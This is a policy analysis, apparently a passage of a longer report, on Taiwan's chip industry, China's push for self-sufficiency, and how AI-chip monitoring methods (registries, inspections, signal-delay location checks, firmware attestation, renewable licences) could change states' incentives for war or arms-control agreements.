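Critics in SOAS China Institute's *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (2023) say that China has already factored the economic losses into its plans and that only a strong defence with American backing would deter it. The same article reports that a proposal meant to frighten Beijing unintentionally gave it material to turn the Taiwanese against Washington. From December 2021, Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found about 2,900 suspicious items from Chinese accounts, many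 claiming that the United States would blow up TSMC.

If the plants would stop anyway once the suppliers left, blowing them up would add little except to make the loss permanent. That might matter to a Chinese government that hoped to do business with ASML again after a few years. But the same hope would give the West bargaining power after an invasion, because it could offer to lift the embargo in return for concessions. It would lose that bargaining power if the plants were destroyed.

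*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* recommends an embargo instead, for much the same purpose. But an embargo already in force cannot serve as a threat, and the United States has been imposing one piece by piece since 2022. Pham and Scholten make this point against the export controls and credit McKinney and Harris with making it earlier.

### TSMC's plants abroad

TSMC had committed $40 billion to Arizona when CFR wrote about it, and by October 2026 its planned American investment had reached $265 billion. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, counts ten planned plants. TSMC is also discussing a very large American factory, Terafab, with Elon Musk. They have no agreement, and TSMC's chief executive insists that TSMC would have to run the factory.

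Young gives ordinary business reasons for some of this. American tariffs and customers push TSMC towards the United States, and Taiwan is short of electricity and young workers. The plants still depend heavily on Taiwan. TSMC has said that it will keep its research and most advanced production there, and the first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips made in Arizona, in 2025, had to be packaged in Taiwan. For the next few years, the United States will have at best a partial substitute for Taiwan's production.

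Analysts disagree about how making more chips in the United States would affect Taiwan's safety. Pham and Scholten expect that the United States would be less willing to support Taiwan's defence if it had enough chips of its own, although they think a plant in Arizona is fine if the rest of the supply chain stays spread among allies. Martin and colleagues instead expect that the United States would support Taiwan more readily if it had less to lose from a disruption. Goldstein fears that TSMC's investment will come to look like a bribe and draw the United States into a war.

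The first two can both be right, about different moments. Once China controls the supply, dependence on the chips gives the United States a reason to give in. In an example with invented numbers, a blockade has already stopped the chips. If the United States resists, it goes without them for two years and loses 5 a year, or 10 in total. If it gives in, the chips return under Chinese control and it loses influence worth 6. Giving in is the smaller loss, so it gives in. If American plants cut the yearly loss to 2, it would lose only 4 by resisting, so it holds out.

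Before any crisis, however, dependence on Taiwanese chips may lead Americans to place more value on a promise to defend Taiwan, if they believe the promise will keep the chips flowing. Moving production to new factories in Arizona probably makes Taiwan a little safer from a blockade but removes one of several American motives for deterring an invasion. Young goes further than most on the second point, fearing that the United States might itself destroy the Taiwanese plants during an invasion once Arizona can replace them.

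### China's own chips

China has fallen far short of its targets for making its own chips. It aimed to produce 40% of what it used by 2020 and 70% by 2025. McCallion puts Chinese companies' share in 2020 at 5.9%, whereas CFR puts self-sufficiency closer to 16%. The higher figure probably includes foreign-owned factories in China. SMIC made a 7-nanometre chip by 2022 without EUV machines, but slowly and, in McCallion's judgement, about four years behind TSMC and Samsung.

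China's effort has since grown. SCSP, an American policy group, describes billions of dollars for reverse engineering and a state-backed consortium to build EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. That is compatible with Pham and Scholten's estimate that China will not have a usable machine before 2030. Huawei's revenue from AI chips has risen quickly, and Chinese companies make up for weaker chips partly by using more of them.

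When Pham and Scholten advise keeping China dependent, they assume that the risk of war is spread over many years. They admit that someone who expects an attack soon might sensibly prefer to keep the American lead in technology.

They give less attention to the motives for attack that self-sufficiency would weaken, such as a Chinese fear of falling behind for ever. Progress in chips makes war more likely if China would attack over sovereignty and only the economic cost holds it back, but less likely if it might attack because it fears permanent inferiority.

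The order in which China replaces foreign chips with its own may matter more than when it finishes. It is far closer to replacing the ordinary chips in cars, appliances and most weapons than the accelerators that train leading AI models. Most of its economy runs on ordinary chips, so replacing them would leave it with much less to lose from a war. But it would still be behind in accelerators and AI, and any fear this causes would remain. On present trends, China could be in that position for several years.

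## Hardware monitoring and how it changes states' incentives

While China lacks good accelerators of its own, foreign suppliers can set conditions on selling or renting them to it. One possible condition is hardware monitoring, meaning technical ways to learn where AI chips are, who holds them or how they are being used. Monitoring might ease the commitment problem, since a buyer's promise to use chips peacefully is more credible if the seller can check it. It might also frighten the buyer, who could see tracking as a step toward letting the seller shut the chips off.

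Engineers have demonstrated several of the monitoring methods, so it is fairly clear what those can do. But no two rival great powers have tried them on each other's AI chips, so claims about their effect on war are based on theory and the history of other arms agreements.

### Counting the chips

A chip registry gives every advanced chip an identifier and records its owners from the factory to the scrapyard. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compares registries to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium. Ansari also rates the readiness of 20 methods of monitoring and enforcement, and judges that a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so few would have to take part.

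A registry relies on what owners report, so someone has to check those reports in person. Ansari rates inspections as usable now, as do Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In their proposal, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed.

Inspectors would not have to see every chip. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a request to see 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. That would probably satisfy an export-control office, but a treaty between great powers would need a stricter test. If a state had moved 1,000 of its million chips, inspectors would have to ask for about 3,000 to have the same chance of noticing. Sampling cannot reveal a chip that never entered the registry, so registration has to begin at the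 foundry.

Inspections also take a lot of staff and show only what was there on the day of the visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, considers video tours that an auditor directs remotely. These cost less than visits, but an owner can stage them more easily.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help establish its own location. A server at a known place sends it a challenge, and the chip responds with a digital signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

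Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the sender. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so a more realistic limit is 1,000 km.

Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur. The nearest part of China, excluding small islands in the South China Sea, is Hainan, about 1,900 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules China out. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a congested network can delay a reply even from the next building. The method therefore works well for confirming that a chip is where it should be, but not for finding a missing one.

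Several servers in different places narrow the area down. In fibre, each millisecond of unexplained delay adds about 100 km of uncertainty. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a law on the subject, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of 20 miles at best from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Either is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the water in Johor, Malaysia.

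IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes signal delay as the most promising way to locate chips. Ansari cites its estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that good accuracy worldwide would take more servers, though fewer than 500, and that Nvidia could prepare its chips with a firmware update. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, engineers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Ansari considers the software version close to ready but thinks a version built to withstand serious tampering still needs research.

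The location check works only while a chip is running and connected, so IAPS warns that it reveals little about chips on ships or in warehouses. It also depends on the key inside the chip staying secret. CSET therefore recommends signal-delay checks backed by a small number of physical inspections. Even a perfect location check cannot identify who is using a chip, because the customer may be logged in from another country.

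### Reports of use, and licences that expire

Nvidia's newer accelerators already produce one kind of signed report, which engineers call attestation. According to Nvidia, the chip measures its own firmware, signs the result and sends it to a server, which compares it with the expected values. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not whether someone is using the chip to design weapons or recommend videos.

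To report how a chip is used, a monitoring system would have to record the computation itself. H100 chips have counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a check on a hostile owner. No tamper-resistant meter exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such features would take 18 months to four years, and that chips with them would take another four years to spread widely enough.

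Inspectors could also ask a developer to save snapshots of a model during training, then re-run parts of the training to see whether the results match. A state would not want a rival to do this on the rival's own machines, so Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both trust not to leak secrets, though they concede this is "a tall order".

Partial information might be enough for compute accounting, in which a data centre declares what its chips did, inspectors verify most of it, and the data centre shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice, could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk. If inspectors accounted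 for 95% of the chips' time, the rest would allow only 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below that threshold. But the unexplained 5% at ten such data centres would add up to 1.6 × 10²⁵, which exceeds it, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

Evidence from outside the chip is less intrusive but also less certain. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs with 95% accuracy, but only when the owner is not trying to disguise it. Another option is to limit how much data can enter and leave a group of chips, so that they could still be used to answer users' questions but could hardly be used in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Ansari is more doubtful about limits built into the chips themselves, and notes that they will matter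 less as training methods need less communication.

Renewable licences go beyond monitoring because they let an outside authority stop the chip. The chip periodically checks for a signed permit, and slows down or stops when the permit expires. In one design that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal speed. In another, 10,000 small security blocks protect different parts of the chip. At about 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. But nobody has yet shown that such a lock would withstand attack by a determined government. Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but those customers have little reason to attack the lock.

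| Method | What it reveals | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Who should have each chip | Close to ready | Depends on honest reports |
| Inspection | Which chips are at a site on a given day | Usable now | Needs many staff and the host's consent |
| Signal delay | Roughly where a working chip is | Software version close to ready | Shows neither the user nor idle chips |
| Signed firmware report | That a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered | On sale | Says nothing about purpose |
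| Signed report of use | How much a chip computed, and possibly what | Needs years of research | Could expose commercial and military secrets |
| Renewable licence | Nothing by itself; lets an authority stop the chip | Needs research; politically speculative | Gives the authority power over the owner |

*Sources: Ansari's ratings; NVIDIA for signed firmware reports.*

### What exists in late 2026

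Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for monitoring large numbers of its chips, comes closest to a working system. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an early version in December 2025 that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported its general release the following May. Nvidia's technical description of the released version covers signed firmware reports, which are limited to Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but does not mention measuring communication delays, so it is unclear how the software establishes a location or how hard that would be to falsify. The program that customers install can read data from the chips but not change their settings, and Nvidia has published its source code.

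On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. A company spokesperson says in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* that tens of millions of its processors are in use in approved countries, so the software covers perhaps 1% of them or less. Nvidia gave no starting date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

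The announcement reversed Nvidia's position. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that an industry group that includes the company had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Three days after the announcement, senators questioned Jensen Huang about smuggling.

Congress may soon require some monitoring. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill required "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export, which could include regular location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42–0 in March 2026, but accounts conflict on whether that version required location checks. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that it did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off,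 and that existing security practices could count toward compliance. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a statement from the bill's supporters, lists location verification as a requirement.

*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence legislation by early November. Eastland, citing unnamed people, reports that the bill received the last approval it needed from a lawmaker on 3 December. This text would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which seems to let companies choose between the two. It was not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

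The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch, but it would not stop Nvidia from building one or a later Congress from requiring one. Supporters say the bill would not create an off switch, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says it "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the clause quoted there says only that the law may not be read as requiring a mechanism such as a kill switch.

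On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip that the US government had just allowed back into the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

The suspicion was still reasonable as a worry about the future, because Nvidia has to obey American law, its customers install its updates, and Congress was openly discussing what to require it to add. But Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, so it had a reason to make the accusation whether or not it believed it.

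### Access on conditions

A supplier that cannot tell honest buyers from dishonest ones may refuse to sell to either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that reliable reports of chips' locations would let governments target export controls more precisely and let owners prove that their chips had not gone to a restricted buyer.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the supplier gains 1 when a buyer keeps its promise and loses 10 when the chips reach a rival's army. If 15% of sales end with the rival's army getting the chips, the average sale is worth 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, and the supplier sells to nobody. If monitoring cut that share to 5%, the average sale would be worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and most buyers would get their chips. According to theories of opportunity cost, those buyers would then have more to lose from a war with the supplier.

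Location checks could work for Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, where the US government mainly fears that chips will be passed on to someone else. They are less promising for China, because the US government objects to what Chinese companies and the Chinese army might do with the chips. Addressing that concern would require reliable reports of how the chips are used, and the technology for that is years away.

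Congress is not offering China that exchange. The same defence package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which Eastland says would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that would permanently ban the most advanced chips. Monitoring in this package supports the refusal to sell by making it harder for chips to reach China through other countries.

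This kind of monitoring makes an embargo more effective, which strengthens any motive China has for preventive war. The effect is probably small, since smuggled chips are a minor part of China's supply. Still, better monitoring can ease tensions or raise them, depending on whether the supplier uses the information to sell more chips or to block more.

### Limits that a rival could check

Hardware monitoring is more likely to reduce the danger of war if two rivals use it to limit their AI programmes together, because each could then check that the other was keeping to the limit.

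The worked case from the theories of war shows how much checking this might take. The challenger there got 2.4 by fighting at once. If its chance of winning later stayed at 0.5, peace could offer it 2.9, and if that chance fell to 0.2, only 1.7. Now suppose both states accept a limit that would keep the chance at 0.5, but undetected cheating would lower it to 0.2. If the challenger believes with probability *p* that the limit is holding, peace is worth

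2.9*p* + 1.7(1 − *p*)

which is more than 2.4 once *p* exceeds 58%. If cheating would leave the challenger with no chance at all, *p* would have to exceed 74%. So verification could prevent this war without being perfect. It only has to make a suspicious government somewhat more confident than it was.

The calculation leaves out timing. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé pointed out that detecting a violation is of little use unless the other side can respond. If inspectors discovered a forbidden model a month after it was completed, they would confirm the challenger's fears too late to help it. Monitoring chips can give earlier warning, because a large training run takes weeks or months and needs chips that have to be delivered beforehand.

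The feasibility studies seem to disagree about whether states could verify such limits. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, even on pessimistic assumptions. A few months earlier, Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. Ansari thinks the methods a treaty most needs are the least developed.

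Much of the difference comes from how much access each side would grant. Scher and Thiergart stress that on-site inspectors can often substitute for missing technology. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore depend far more on inspectors than on monitoring built into chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* also calls systems "possible" even if building them would take major investment. Ansari argues that hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

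An agreed limit on the number of computing operations would also separate permitted projects from forbidden ones, which mutual assured AI malfunction does not do. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so a limit that looked safe when the agreement was signed might allow a dangerous model a few years later. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly and negotiate again each time.

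### The supplier's off switch

A chip embargo now gives its target time to adjust, and licences would take that time away. If chips needed a new permit every 90 days, a country that quarrelled with the supplier would lose all of its licensed accelerators within three months. In 1941, Japan's navy thought it had enough oil for 18 months. A chip embargo with licences would therefore be much closer to the oil embargo on Japan than anything the United States has done with chips. Under trade expectations theory, the licences would also make a dependent state that expected a quarrel far more nervous.

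Ansari considers this more a political obstacle than a technical one, since many states would refuse to give another government that kind of power over them. China obviously would refuse, and European governments, which already worry about losing American cloud services, might be almost as reluctant.

Location software does not have this power, but buyers cannot easily verify this. They can read the source code that Nvidia has published, but not everything in the chip's firmware. In Farrell and Newman's terms, a supplier that says it wants only the panopticon cannot easily prove that it is not also building a chokepoint.

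Such suspicion could speed up decoupling, and the H20 affair is the best evidence available. In August 2025, within weeks of the regulator's questions, Beijing reportedly urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. By late 2026, Eastland reports, Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia's market there might have shrunk anyway, because both governments had restricted it for other reasons. The case shows that tracking gives Beijing an argument for buying Chinese chips, but it doesn't show that the argument changed many purchases.

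The effect of monitoring also depends on what chips a buyer could get otherwise. A Chinese company that could have bought unmonitored chips will see monitoring as a new threat and look harder for substitutes. One that couldn't have bought them may accept monitored chips and put off switching to Huawei. American policy now prevents most Chinese buyers from getting the best chips, with or without monitoring.

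### What an attacker could learn

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals keep paying for arms races that both would be better off ending because agreements are hard to monitor. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side attack. Often no arrangement meets both conditions, so the arms race continues even though each state would have kept its word.

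One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where UN inspectors looking for banned weapons had to examine the organisations that also protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those organisations, and American and British aircraft bombed some of their sites in December 1998. A government in Iraq's position could reasonably fear inspectors even if it had no banned weapons left. By contrast, the first Soviet-American limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, covered launchers that each side could count from satellites without visiting a base.

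How much chip tracking endangers data centres depends heavily on the method. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, fears that tracking would broadcast sensitive locations. A signal-delay check would hardly do this, because it locates a chip only to within a circle 30 to 100 km across, which is far too large to aim a missile at. Scher and Thiergart also point out that such a check could reveal a chip's general location without letting foreigners into the building.

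Hoefer's worry applies more to a registry with street addresses, and even more to inspections. An inspector who can count chips can also see the transformers and cooling equipment, which an attacker would want to hit. The largest data centres are already easy to see from orbit, so their owners have little secrecy to lose. But after the Iranian strikes, the Emirates is considering storing its most sensitive data in caverns, and a full inspection would undo much of that protection.

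Monitoring software can also reveal information about a country's chips to people outside the agreement. Tom's Hardware reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 banned Nvidia chips in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. Lava found them through a standard Nvidia monitoring tool, meant for maintenance, that was visible from the internet. It could not tell where the chips were.

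Information about strength can be as sensitive as information about targets. If an accurate count showed that China had much less computing power than Washington assumed, some Americans would worry less, but others might conclude that the United States should press its advantage now. An accurate count of American chips could also convince Beijing that it was further behind than it had feared. The argument that transparency prevents war depends on the truth being reassuring, which it may not be for the weaker side in a race.

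The problem is hardest for reports of how chips are used. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements are most difficult for technologies whose military and civilian versions look alike and which armed forces and businesses both use widely. AI chips fit that description well. A cluster's owner might have to reveal a commercial model's design or an army's plans to show that the cluster is not training a forbidden model. Trusted hardware could in principle confirm a single fact, such as the total number of operations, and hide the rest. The strongest reason to develop such hardware is that it might create an arrangement that meets both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions where none exists now.

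Nuclear inspectors have found cruder compromises. In 2004 Brazil refused to let them see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant, saying it wanted to protect its technology. Brazil and the inspectors eventually agreed that screens would hide part of the machinery while the inspectors checked what went in and came out. Inspectors at a data centre might similarly measure electricity use and network traffic without seeing the chips, though they would be less certain of their findings.

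### Who runs the monitoring

One side controls the monitoring systems available in 2026. They send data to Nvidia's servers, and the American government can audit it. They are suitable for enforcing American export controls, since the United States only needs to monitor its customers. They can't support an agreement between equals, because they give China no information about American data centres.

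Rival states have run monitoring jointly before. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which both had secretive nuclear programmes, set up an agency that still sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. The example is encouraging but easy to overrate, because several years earlier both countries had replaced military governments with civilian ones and begun to trust each other.

Joint control of chips would mean location servers in several countries, designs that engineers from both sides could examine, and keys that no single government held. Scher and Thiergart's neutral data centre is a similar proposal. These arrangements address the fear of a hidden off switch better than a supplier's assurances can, but they would take far longer to negotiate than a condition in a sales contract.

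Ansari describes proposals in which all of a group of governments, or a majority, would have to approve a chip's licence. The voting rule determines which governments can cut off others' chips. In a group of five, if all must sign to renew a licence, any one of them can stop the chips by doing nothing. If three signatures are enough, no government can stop the chips alone, but any three can act against the other two. If chips keep working unless all five agree to stop them, the owner's government can always refuse, so the threat of a shutdown doesn't deter any member from cheating. Any voting rule that lets the group cut off a member for cheating also lets it cut off a member that is merely unpopular.

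Ansari calls joint approval of training runs speculative, with no prototype and no agreed answer to what happens when a signatory fails to respond. Joint monitoring without any power to disable chips looks much more attainable, because states would only have to accept being watched.

### Once China makes its own chips

American monitoring methods that rely on features inside Nvidia chips cover only the computing done on those chips. Huawei's accelerators, for example, do not communicate with American servers. As Chinese companies replace foreign chips, the United States will lose both its view of Chinese computing and the reward it could offer in return for closer monitoring.

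The chips with the best monitoring may well become common only as China stops needing them. Ansari cites an estimate that if serious work on tamper-resistant meters began in 2027, they would be ready between mid-2028 and 2031 and widespread between 2032 and 2035. Pham and Scholten think China could have a working EUV machine from 2030. Both forecasts are rough, and China would still have to build an industry around a working machine.

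Methods that need no cooperation from the chipmaker will last longer. Satellites can still find large buildings that give off a lot of heat, and electricity use still roughly indicates how much computing is done inside. Inspectors can count Huawei chips as easily as Nvidia ones, if China lets them in. They would also have to visit Chinese foundries, since a registry of chips made at TSMC would miss everything SMIC made.

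A self-sufficient China might find an agreement easier to accept. Monitoring would no longer come from a company that could cut off China's chip supply, and the two sides would be trading access to their own data centres on more equal terms. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that engineers might design and test in less than two years and then attach to existing chips from any manufacturer. The two governments could specify such a device together and each inspect the other's copies. But Washington could no longer offer a self-sufficient China chips in return for an agreement, and would have to open its own data centres instead.
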